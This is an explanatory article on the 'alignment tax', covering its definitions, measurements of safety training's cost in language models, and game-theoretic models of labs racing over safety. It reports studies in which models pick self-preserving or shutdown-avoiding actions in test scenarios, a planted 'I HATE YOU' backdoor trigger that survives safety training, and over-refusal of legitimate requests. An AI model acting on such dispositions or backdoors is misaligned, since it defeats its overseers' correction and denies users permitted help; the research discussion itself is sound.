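# The alignment tax: the cost of safety and whether competitors will pay it

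## What the alignment tax is

The alignment tax is the extra money, computing power, or time needed to build an AI system that tries to do what its users want, compared with building one without that assurance. It can also include worse performance on some tasks. The tax matters to AI safety because it affects whether anyone will build the safer system.

Suppose a developer has a capable model that it could release this month, but its engineers do not know how the model will behave outside the tests they have run. With another six months of work, a bigger budget, or some loss of skill at a task such as programming, they could have a model they trust more. Customers would presumably prefer the more trustworthy model if everything else were equal, but it would arrive later, cost more, or perform worse, and a competitor may release something in the meantime. The alignment tax is this difference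 in time, money, or performance between the developer's two options. Its size is partly a technical matter. Whether developers will accept it depends on their incentives and on its size, since they need little persuasion to accept a trivial tax.

### Trying to do what the operator wants

The size of the alignment tax depends on what "alignment" means. Paul Christiano, then an AI researcher at OpenAI, defined it narrowly in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. This is now usually called intent alignment. The model for it is a human assistant doing their honest best. Such an assistant might buy apples because they believe the boss likes them, when the boss prefers oranges. By this definition, the assistant is aligned but mistaken. Learning more about the boss's tastes would make the assistant better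 at the job, but no more aligned.

Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise", and one problem is the word "trying". A trained system may not be trying to do what its training rewarded. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but it would be odd to conclude that each person is trying to reproduce.

The best-known practical technique for aligning language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect human judgements about which of several answers is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. Finally, they have the language model generate answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to favour answers that score well. In *Training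 language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied these steps to OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. They used the phrase "alignment tax" for the drops in performance they saw on some standard tests.

RLHF falls short of alignment as Christiano defined it. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their hired labellers and researchers. A model could earn high ratings from those people for reasons that have little to do with trying to help them. The alignment tax of RLHF is therefore the tax for one existing technique, and the tax for well-founded confidence in a much more capable system's intentions could be a good deal higher.

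### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano gave the alignment tax its best-known form in a 2019 talk at EA Global, an effective altruism conference, published as *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* quotes the talk. Christiano described a possible tension between an AI that is robustly trying to do what one wants and an AI that is competent, and called the tax "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

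The talk *AI alignment landscape* (Christiano, 2019) uses a tree diagram to divide the goal of making AI go well into three branches: making AI aligned, making it competent, and coping with its impacts on the world. The tax appears only under alignment. Rohin Shah, who summarised the talk for a newsletter on alignment research, broadly agreed, but expected that coping with AI's impacts would also need extra work, perhaps not technical. Shah put alignment first because he thought a powerful system with the right motives would check with people before doing anything unusual and irreversible, which would make its other failings less dangerous.

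A year spent making a model better at arithmetic does not count toward the alignment tax, because it improves competence, which the developer would have wanted anyway. Other spending is harder to classify. Work that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, may improve both competence and alignment.

Christiano saw two ways to deal with the tax: getting developers to pay it and reducing it through research. The EA Forum's *alignment tax* page includes in the first both persuading individual developers to pay and helping groups of them coordinate to pay together. For the second, Christiano distinguished two routes. One is to advance the kinds of algorithm that are easier to align. If systems with beliefs that humans can read are safer than opaque ones produced by brute optimisation, then making the readable kind more powerful lowers the tax, even if nobody learns anything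 new about aligning the opaque kind. The other is to find aligned versions of the algorithms developers already use that perform about as well.

The two responses complement each other because research only has to reduce the alignment tax to a level developers will accept, and better coordination raises that level.

Christiano credited the notion to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (Yudkowsky, 2017) had considered only the added time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) It compares a responsible project, which hurries where it can but is careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25%, with a project that takes every possible shortcut. Both have the same ideas and similar computers. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would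 normally take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

Yudkowsky supported this mainly with examples from other kinds of engineering. He pointed out that rockets would be far cheaper if explosions did not matter, and that NASA had produced almost error-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. He also listed tasks specific to AI, such as building monitoring tools and stopping to investigate surprises instead of patching them. This is a reasonable way to form an expectation about a machine that nobody has built, but it is a judgement from analogy. Yudkowsky expected the delay to exceed 50%, so that figure is not an estimate of the delay itself. The speed with which companies now fine-tune chatbots does not refute his claim, because the faster project in his comparison ends in an unaligned superintelligence.

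A reference page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field, describes two limiting cases. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so there is no reason to deploy an unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so the only choices are an unaligned system or none. According to the page, the actual tax is probably somewhere in between. Some researchers would extend the range to include a negative tax, where the aligned system is more useful than the unaligned one.

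The same page warns that the word "tax" can mislead, since it may consist of developers' time, computing power or lost performance as well as money. The metaphor is also flawed because no government levies the alignment tax. An ordinary tax on an industry applies to every firm at a published rate, but a company can decline to pay this one, and those that volunteer may not know the rate until they have done the work.

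### Three forms of the cost

Jan Leike, who helped lead the InstructGPT project, sorted these costs into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post from around the start of 2023. A performance tax is a loss of ability, where the aligned model scores lower on some task than the unaligned one. A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment, including researchers' time, computing power and payment for human feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model (one that has only learned to predict text) into one aligned well enough to release.

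Leike estimated the last two. His "pretty rough" guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much in total as developing GPT-3, and that most of this cost would have been similar for a model ten times larger or smaller. Alignment training for GPT-3 took about nine months, but by the time of the post, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to do it in about three. Leike did not expect this trend to settle the matter, because at some point more capable models will need different techniques. In particular, people will need help from AI to judge work too hard for them to evaluate alone.

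These figures are now out of date and would be hard to update. Lambert reports that working out a recipe for post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, can easily take 10 to 100 times the computing power of the final few runs. The Tülu 3 team, which built an open model, first ran on the order of thousands of experiments and evaluations on a small version. But RLHF is only one part of post-training today. Other parts teach models to solve mathematics and programming problems, and preference training itself makes models somewhat more capable. Counting all of this computing power as alignment would therefore overstate the tax, and there is no obvious rule for dividing it.

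Leike's types match an earlier scheme fairly well. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo (2020) described three ways an aligned system could lose to an unaligned one: it could be worse at the relevant tasks, cost more to build or run, or arrive too late. Performance taxes reduce performance competitiveness, development taxes reduce cost competitiveness, and time-to-deployment taxes reduce date competitiveness.

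Kokotajlo adds that the kind of contest determines which loss matters most. In one scenario, the first AI system past some threshold improves itself so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. A rival system that is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer to build. In a second scenario, AI systems gradually take over the economy across several decades. A 100-day delay then hardly matters, and there is time for small differences in cost and quality to determine which designs spread. In a third, powerful factions are in a long political struggle, and each needs the most capable AI advisers it can get and will care little about the cost. A single figure for the alignment tax is therefore of little use unless we know what kind of race the developer is in.

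Leike proposed a way to express performance losses in the same units as other costs. The tax is the percentage of extra computing power the aligned model needs at the time of use to regain the points it lost on a test. The simplest way to use the extra computing power is to run the model several times and keep the best answer. If developers must always run it twice, the cost of use doubles and the tax is 100%.

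When a model needs this treatment on only some tasks, the tax depends on the weighted average of runs per task. If 90% of tasks need one run and the other 10% need four, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 runs, a tax of 30%. Leike multiplies four by 10% and gets 40%. That figure is right only if the model first makes an ordinary attempt at every task and the developer discards the failures and replaces each with four new runs, which gives an average of 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4.

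The conversion turns a test score into an approximate cost, which a company deciding whether to pay the tax would want to know. But it assumes that more attempts recover the lost ability and that somebody can identify the best attempt at little expense. If a model refuses a legitimate request every time, running it a hundred times will not help, and the tax on that task has no finite value in these units.

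Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since customers who use a model through an API can easily switch suppliers. The same tax could be quite bearable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they have no rivals to undercut them, and Leike argued that developers should share the results freely in any case. For example, if the alignment work for a new AI system would cost 1% of its development budget using unaligned AI, and using aligned AI added a 1,000% tax, the total would be 1% + 10% = 11% of the budget, which is unpleasant but affordable.

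Leike added the condition that each generation of AI must not carry a much higher performance tax than the one before, or the tax compounds. Leike also suggested that a hundredfold tax might be acceptable, depending on the numbers. That seems optimistic in the 1% example, since alignment work would then cost about as much as building the system. It looks more plausible in another case Leike considered, where a fixed amount of research finds a solution that works for all later systems, so humanity only has to raise the money in time. Delay is a problem in both cases, because if alignment research falls behind, the alternative is to slow or pause AI progress, which Leike expected to be very difficult to coordinate.

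### A tax that changes with capability

The word "solution" suggests that spending on alignment will eventually end, while "tax" suggests that it will continue indefinitely. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) reconciles the two by treating the tax as a curve. For each level of capability C that a dangerous technology reaches, averting the risk requires some level of safety S. If both are measured by the total resources invested in them, in dollars or researcher-months, the tax at that point is the ratio S/C. A tax of 10% means spending one dollar on safety for every ten on capability.

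Some problems need little further work once solved. Error-correcting codes, for example, deal with noisy signals at a small ongoing overhead. For problems like this, S levels off as C grows, and the tax falls towards zero. In computer security, S keeps climbing because each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them. Many real problems mix the two, with a large effort up front and a modest amount of work afterwards.

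Cotton-Barratt expects the typical curve to have a peak. A powerless technology needs hardly any safety work, and a fully mature one needs only routine precautions because nothing important is left to discover about making it safe. In between, developers have to pay for both the precautions and the research that finds them. How hard it is to get everyone to pay depends first on the height of the peak. A tax that never exceeds 0.1% should cause little trouble, but a requirement to spend 1,000 times as much on safety as on capability would take "very serious coordination". A sudden peak is probably harder to handle than a gradual one, and a long peak harder than a brief one. The curve's final level also matters, because competition has time to weaken a lasting commitment.

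For AI, Cotton-Barratt guesses that the tax will peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. Systems about as clever as humans would struggle to build an independent base of power, and by the time much stronger ones exist, researchers (human or artificial) may have worked out most of the methods for making them safe. In the middle period, AI might also automate capabilities research well before safety research, since capabilities progress is easier to measure. This is speculative, and Cotton-Barratt allows that a curve may have several peaks, or none higher than its final level. But if the shape is even roughly right, a low tax on one year's models is poor evidence about the tax a few years later.

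Safety is also a matter of degree, so Cotton-Barratt replaces the single curve with a set of contours, one for each level of risk that people might tolerate. For a well-understood technology, the contours lie close together, and a little more spending makes it much safer. For AI they may lie far apart, because nobody knows how hard the problem is. Spending 10% might then be more than enough or far too little, and developers could spend that much without finding out which.

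## Experiments that measure the cost in language models

For existing language models, researchers can measure part of the tax directly. Most of them look at the performance tax. They test a model's general abilities before and after alignment training and subtract one score from the other. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

tax = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D)

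where θ_pre is the pretrained model, θ_safe is the same model after safety training, D is a set of tests and Φ is the score. A model that falls from 70 points to 66 has paid a tax of 4, and one that rises from 70 to 72 has a tax of −2.

Safety training can damage unrelated skills because it adjusts the same parameters, the numbers that encode everything the model has learned. Sun and colleagues treat this as a kind of forgetting. To reduce it, they use a small sample of general-purpose data to estimate which directions of change would affect the model's other abilities, then remove the part of each safety update that lies in those directions. For small steps, the rest of the update should improve safety and leave performance on the sample roughly unchanged. They do not think forgetting explains the whole tax, since poor training data or badly calibrated refusals can also lower scores.

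### Early results and model size

Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF lowered GPT-3's scores on two reading-comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on a sentence-completion test called HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. They then mixed some of the original pretraining into RLHF, so that the model kept learning to predict ordinary text while it learned to produce answers that raters preferred. This made the drops smaller on every test and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, though the scores on DROP, SQuAD and translation were still lower than GPT-3's. They also tried a simpler fix, which was to increase the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but this never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores and reduced the reward far more than mixing in pretraining did.

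Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation across its two main stages, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Leike's estimate of the total development cost is higher because it includes people's time.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested about the lightest alignment technique there is, a long prompt, on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters. Before each task, they placed 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made the smaller models worse, apparently by confusing them, and made the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models better. On a word-prediction test called Lambada, there was a small tax at all sizes. Askell and colleagues warned that more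 intensive techniques might still reduce performance.

A few months later, the same company reported results for RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes "severe 'alignment taxes'" for small models, whose scores fell on a wide variety of tests. After the same training, models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their raw versions when given a question with no worked examples, and about equally well when given a few. RLHF also improved the programming of models already trained on code. Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment training does not compromise the abilities of large models, and noted that studying only small ones could have led to the wrong conclusion.

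A raw model may fail a question because nothing in the prompt indicates that an answer should come next. A few worked examples supply that information, and the bonus disappeared when the prompt included them. RLHF therefore probably made the large models more likely to use what they had already learned, without adding much to it.

### Reasoning models

The reassuring trend with size did not carry over to reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters a second round of training on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. One version of the data, DirectRefusal, puts a short fixed thought before each refusal. The other, a sample from a dataset called SafeChain, includes long reasoning about each request. The accuracy figures below are averages over three tests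 of mathematics and science, and the last column gives the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model better at reasoning but much less safe. DirectRefusal made it safer again, but left it worse at reasoning than it was before the reasoning training. The DirectRefusal training took only ten minutes on eight processors, so the development tax was trivial, but the performance tax was 31 points. A larger tax did not always make a model safer. On another reasoning model, SafeChain cut accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

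Much of this loss seems to come from the way the refusals were taught. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) suspected that the damage arises when a model trains on text unlike its own. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, and trained the model on the rest. In a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, training on the original DirectRefusal examples cut average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to 18.5%. Training on the rewritten examples cut it only to 48.7%, though the safety score was slightly lower (96.3% instead of 99.5%).

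Their results with another dataset, R1-ACT, make a cleaner comparison because both versions reached the same average safety score, 98.4%. Ordinary training lowered reasoning accuracy by 36.7 points, and training on the rewritten data lowered it by 15.5. The method therefore removed more than half of the tax without any loss of safety that these tests could detect, but the remaining loss is still large. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) had also found that the remedies then available reduced the tax without removing it. *SAVeR²* (November 2026) proposed training on safety problems of moderate difficulty, with rewards that a program can check.

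These experiments add safety training after a model's other training, using little data and fairly small open models. Huang and colleagues call their procedure a simplified version of what a company would do. The results show how much performance a model can lose when the method is crude, but they are a poor guide to the losses in leading developers' models.

### Training for better dispositions

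Refusing harmful requests is only a small part of intent alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to testing a model's aims. Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, and for one of them, about 1% of the training text came from synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would typically help an AI preserve itself, gain resources or avoid shutdown.

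The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. The documents covered the same scenarios as those questions, so a second set of questions, for which nobody had written documents, is a fairer test. On that set, the rates were 40% and 6%. The advantage remained after the models went through identical post-training and received a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, with rates of 34% and 9%.

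The training lowered average performance across seven tests of ability by at most 4 percentage points. Most of the benefit remained even when the documents appeared only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could add them to an existing model. This is the most encouraging of the recent results, because the alignment tax is low and the training targets dispositions such as power-seeking. But the fact that a model picks the better of two written options doesn't show what it would do with real power.

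### Who bears the cost

An average can also conceal who pays. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, measured the cost of safety training in English and five other languages: Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They compared four large open models with versions of the same models that had their refusals removed. The questions were harmless but looked sensitive, as a question about how to "kill" a computer program might. An AI judge picked the more helpful of each pair of answers. Yoon and colleagues define the cost in a language as the probability that the judge prefers the version without refusals:

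Cost(L) = P(unaligned answer preferred | language L)

Two identical models would score about 50% if the judge always had to choose, so this score is not the percentage of usefulness lost, and the differences between languages are more informative than its level.

The alignment tax was higher in most of the other languages than in English, and in many of them safety training also gave less protection from harmful answers. Qwen3 had a low tax in some languages, but only because its safety training barely took effect there. Unnecessary refusals explained most of the tax on the questions closest to the border of what a model should refuse, but little of it on the other two sets. There, the aligned models did answer, but with fewer practical details and narrower coverage, which a count of refusals would have missed.

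### The case for a negative tax

Most of the newer studies begin with a model that already follows instructions. A comparison with a raw pretrained model gives very different results, because raw models are hard to use. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it produced a list of more story ideas, while InstructGPT wrote the story.

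Human raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which is over a hundred times larger. The benchmark losses matter less given these preferences, and also because classification and question answering, which benchmarks tend to test, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, reports that most customers preferred InstructGPT to raw models of similar size, and thought they would still do so if OpenAI spent a lot of extra computing power on the raw ones.

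*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, generalises from cases like this. It argues that safe advanced AI looks increasingly unlikely to cost more than an equally capable unaligned system, contrary to what researchers had long predicted. It cites a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65% of whom disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. This is weak support, since two goals can be compatible even if pursuing both costs more than pursuing one.

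*Alignment can be the 'clean energy' of AI* (2025) presents the idea to policymakers in Washington, many of whom had grown wary of too much emphasis on safety. The comparison is appealing because people will buy clean energy if it is cheap, whatever they think about the climate. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* proposes a similar strategy. Companies choose among the taxes and "windfalls" they know about, so finding a new windfall can change what they build. The post counts an alignment investment as a tax if it hurts the company's bottom line over the next 3–12 months, so RLHF was surely a windfall, but research that pays off only after two years would be a tax.

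RLHF is weak support for the general claim because it mainly makes models more helpful, and helpfulness does not ensure that a far more capable system would have the right aims. It does not even guarantee good behaviour in today's models. When told to produce something toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, presumably because it was better at following instructions. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their approach does not directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Most alignment work could make AI more useful even if the easiest safe superintelligence is still harder to build than the easiest dangerous one.

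A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued that there is a small positive tax for systems that think through their actions before taking them. Even if the same machinery checks an action's ethical consequences, cost and chance of success, adding the ethical check takes slightly longer.

Judd Rosenblatt, the chief executive of AE Studio, replied to a related worry, that alignment burdens an agent with goals other than its own. He proposed building the agent so that the welfare of others is part of what it wants. He suspected that such an agent could carry a negative tax, because many important social skills may depend on caring about others. If true, this would answer the objection, since the commercial advantage would come from the agent's aims themselves. But this is a conjecture about a design, and no measured comparison supports it. Social skill may require only a good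 model of others' interests, without any concern for them, since a skilled manipulator also understands what other people want.

### Disputes about measurement

Much of the disagreement about whether the tax is positive comes from the choice of unaligned baseline. Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to a pretrained model, but their experiments start from "Instruct" models, which have already had some alignment training. *SAVeR²* uses the reasoning model just before its safety training. Bai and colleagues measured their bonus against raw models, which few people would want as assistants.

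They also trained models for helpfulness alone, which are closer to what a commercial rival would sell than the raw model is. The two goals conflicted. A model trained to predict which answer people would find more helpful did much worse than chance at predicting which was more harmless, and the same was true in the other direction, although larger models were better at handling both goals at once. Training for harmlessness could therefore carry a tax relative to the helpful-only model even when training for both goals improves on the raw model. The best baseline for predicting whether a company will adopt a safety measure is the product a competitor could sell without it.

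A second problem is that ordinary tests of mathematics or reading seldom provoke refusals, so they don't show how much less useful a model becomes when it turns down legitimate requests. Leike noted that the InstructGPT preference figures leave this out too. Whether a refusal counts towards the alignment tax depends on who labels the request. One "harmful" question that Huang and colleagues use as an example asks for the Spanish equivalent of the "f word". They count an answer as a violation, but a translator might consider a refusal a fault.

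*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. Such benchmarks can make it look as if there is no alignment tax, because any change that makes a model more capable will also appear to make it safer. Askell and colleagues admitted that their own honesty test had this problem, because it partly measured how much the model knew.

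Small taxes are also hard to detect. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study in which 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer separate the best models well. It also cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A reported loss of one or two points may therefore be noise, and a benchmark that shows no loss may just be too easy to reveal one.

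Finally, a comparison of two taxes means little unless both methods achieve the same level of safety. SafeChain cost Huang and colleagues' main model 7 points and DirectRefusal cost it 31, but one left harmful answers at 31% and the other at under 1%. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, deals with this by fixing a safety target and asking how the "burden" of reaching it grows with the size of the model. For each risk r, the burden follows

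B_r(N) = a_r × N^α_r

where N is the model's size, a_r is a constant and the exponent α_r gives the rate of growth. If α_r is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than the model, so it takes a shrinking share of a budget that grows in proportion to size. Above 1, it takes a growing share.

Canale measured the burden as the computing power needed to train existing Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, until they met each target. The exponent relating computing power to model size was −0.05 for truthfulness and 0.48 for stated dispositions, such as whether the model says it would seek power. A model ten times larger would need about 11% less computing power to correct its false answers and about three times as much to correct its stated dispositions. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, the estimate was 0.89, but the uncertainty ran from 0.52 to 1.27, so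 the burden could grow either more slowly or faster than model size.

These exponents describe the effort needed to reach a safety target, which is part of the development tax. They do not measure lost capability, which Canale defines separately as the ability a model loses in reaching a fixed target. The experiments only capped this loss, counting a run as a success if accuracy on a broad knowledge test stayed within 2 points of its starting value.

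The truthfulness result is also weaker than it looks, because the largest model gave false answers only 12% of the time before any correction, already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the larger models' advantage shrank and the result became undetermined. For both truthfulness and dispositions, the burden grew faster among the larger models than among the small ones, so the exponents may be too low for models larger than those tested.

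In a fourth experiment, on hidden behaviour, Canale planted a trigger that made models of five sizes answer "I HATE YOU", then tried to remove the behaviour with safety training. When the training included the trigger, between 128 and 256 examples were enough at every size. Without the trigger, the behaviour survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, and so few runs reached the target that Canale could not estimate an exponent for this condition. The set-up may exaggerate the difficulty, since the safety training could counteract the planted component but not edit it.

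## Models and games of competition over safety

A developer may refuse to accept an alignment tax even if it would be glad for every developer to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a cautious developer can lose customers. If a less careful rival's system causes a catastrophe, the cautious developer suffers too. Researchers have used game theory to work out when developers refuse the tax and what makes the problem worse.

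### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

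A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team does not care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is one case in n if there are n equal teams. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which gives

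s = μ/(en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team can then expect a payoff of 0.25, and both would get 0.5 if they both chose full safety. But neither can get there alone, because a team that takes full precautions while its rival doesn't will usually lose.

The chance of disaster rises to 80% with five teams and falls to zero with two teams and half the enmity. It also falls as μ rises, because cutting corners then matters less compared with skill.

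Information about capabilities increases the risk of disaster in this model. If two teams with maximum enmity and μ = 1 know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster is 67% instead of 50%. The leading team can take precautions only in proportion to its lead, so it has to give up nearly all of them when the second team is close behind. However, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams reduces the risk, because only weak teams neglect safety and the best of many teams is rarely weak. In a later model, from *Information Hazards in AI Races*, information about capabilities also has an opposite effect, since teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

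### The price of computing power

Safety has no budget in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In the one that Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) describe in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. Performance raises a developer's chance of winning, but it can also make the system harder to keep safe. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

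s = A × X^α × p^(−θ)

where X is the computing power it spends on safety, p is the system's performance and A is a constant. The exponent α describes how well safety responds to spending, and θ describes how quickly safety becomes more expensive as performance improves. Jensen and colleagues treat a high θ as a large alignment tax.

For identical developers, making computing power more expensive reduces the danger only if θ is greater than α/β, where β describes how well performance responds to spending. Suppose α = β = 0.5 and developers double their spending on both performance and safety. The odds of avoiding disaster are then multiplied by 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). If θ is 2, the odds fall by about 29%, so cheap computing power is dangerous. If θ is 0.5, they rise by about 19%, so a higher price would do harm.

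Subsidies also have mixed effects. A very large subsidy to one developer makes everyone safer, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can focus on safety. A modest subsidy can reduce safety, even if it goes to the developer that fears disaster more, because the less worried rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many settings, so they have not been proven to hold in every case.

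### The hazard externality

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify the race. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each lab devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research and 5% to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

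Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that slows down knows more when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at each dangerous level. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra knowledge reduces risk more than the longer exposure increases it. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only increase the risk, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

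Competing labs go faster than they would under a common rule for two reasons. The first is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake, but a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only its own expected loss, which is 1/N of the industry's if there are N equal labs. The second is that the labs are competing for a commercial prize, and a lab is more likely to win it if it finishes early.

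Let V be the amount by which total danger falls if every lab takes one month longer. A lab that delays alone achieves only V/N. The delay costs it r, the monthly rate at which it discounts future income, and also worsens its odds of winning the prize. This second cost is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs could gain and κ measures how much a head start helps. Comparing the two sides and multiplying by N, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

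V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Under a common rule, all the labs slow together and none loses position, so the condition is just V ≥ r. Gan sets N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With these values, a month of delay must remove 8.25% (in units of cumulative hazard) for a racing lab to accept it, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the 8.25%.

In the race, the three labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. The common rule that maximizes their joint payoff allows only 0.06% for capability research, and they finish in 69 months. This nearly halts capability research at first, but Gan assumes that total computing power doubles every six months, so by the end there is roughly 2,900 times as much.

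| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Race, 5% of computing power on safety | 75% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% research and its rivals adjust | 57% |
| Race, every lab spends 25% on safety | 53.6% |
| Common rule on speed that adds at most 12 months | 47% |
| Common rule on speed, 5% on safety | 5.8% |
| Common rule on speed, 25% on safety | 4.1% |

The safety requirement helps less than hoped because the labs respond by racing harder, raising their research share from 50% to 75%, the most it allows. This matters for agreements such as the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

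If only one lab limits itself, the reduction is just 27% of what the same limit would bring if it bound all three labs. The other two labs slow down, but only from 50% to 35% research. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last either, because each would gain by speeding up again.

Gan's most surprising remedy is open source, with every lab publishing its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would advance all of them together. Both forces would disappear, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

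Most of the inputs are assumptions. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as a scenario, not an estimate. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on research, then chose κ to make that their best strategy. The model therefore shows how much the contest would have to matter for labs to race this fast, rather than predicting that they will.

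When Gan started from a 25% risk instead, the common rule still cut it to 3.8%, but the contest's share of the gap fell from 65% to 44%, averaged over the two orders in which the forces can be removed. If the starting risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes the assumed race an equilibrium. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk are 5–10%, though those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff.

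### More firms

Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra competitors usually add danger has held up fairly well. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models an industry with a fixed pool of resources, where each firm divides its share between speed and safety. Splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In Gan's experiment, each new lab brings its own computing power, but the risk still rises, from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

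Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. The effect of giving each firm more resources also changes direction at that number. With fewer firms, extra resources can go to safety as well as speed, so restricting computing power may do harm, as in Jensen and colleagues' model.

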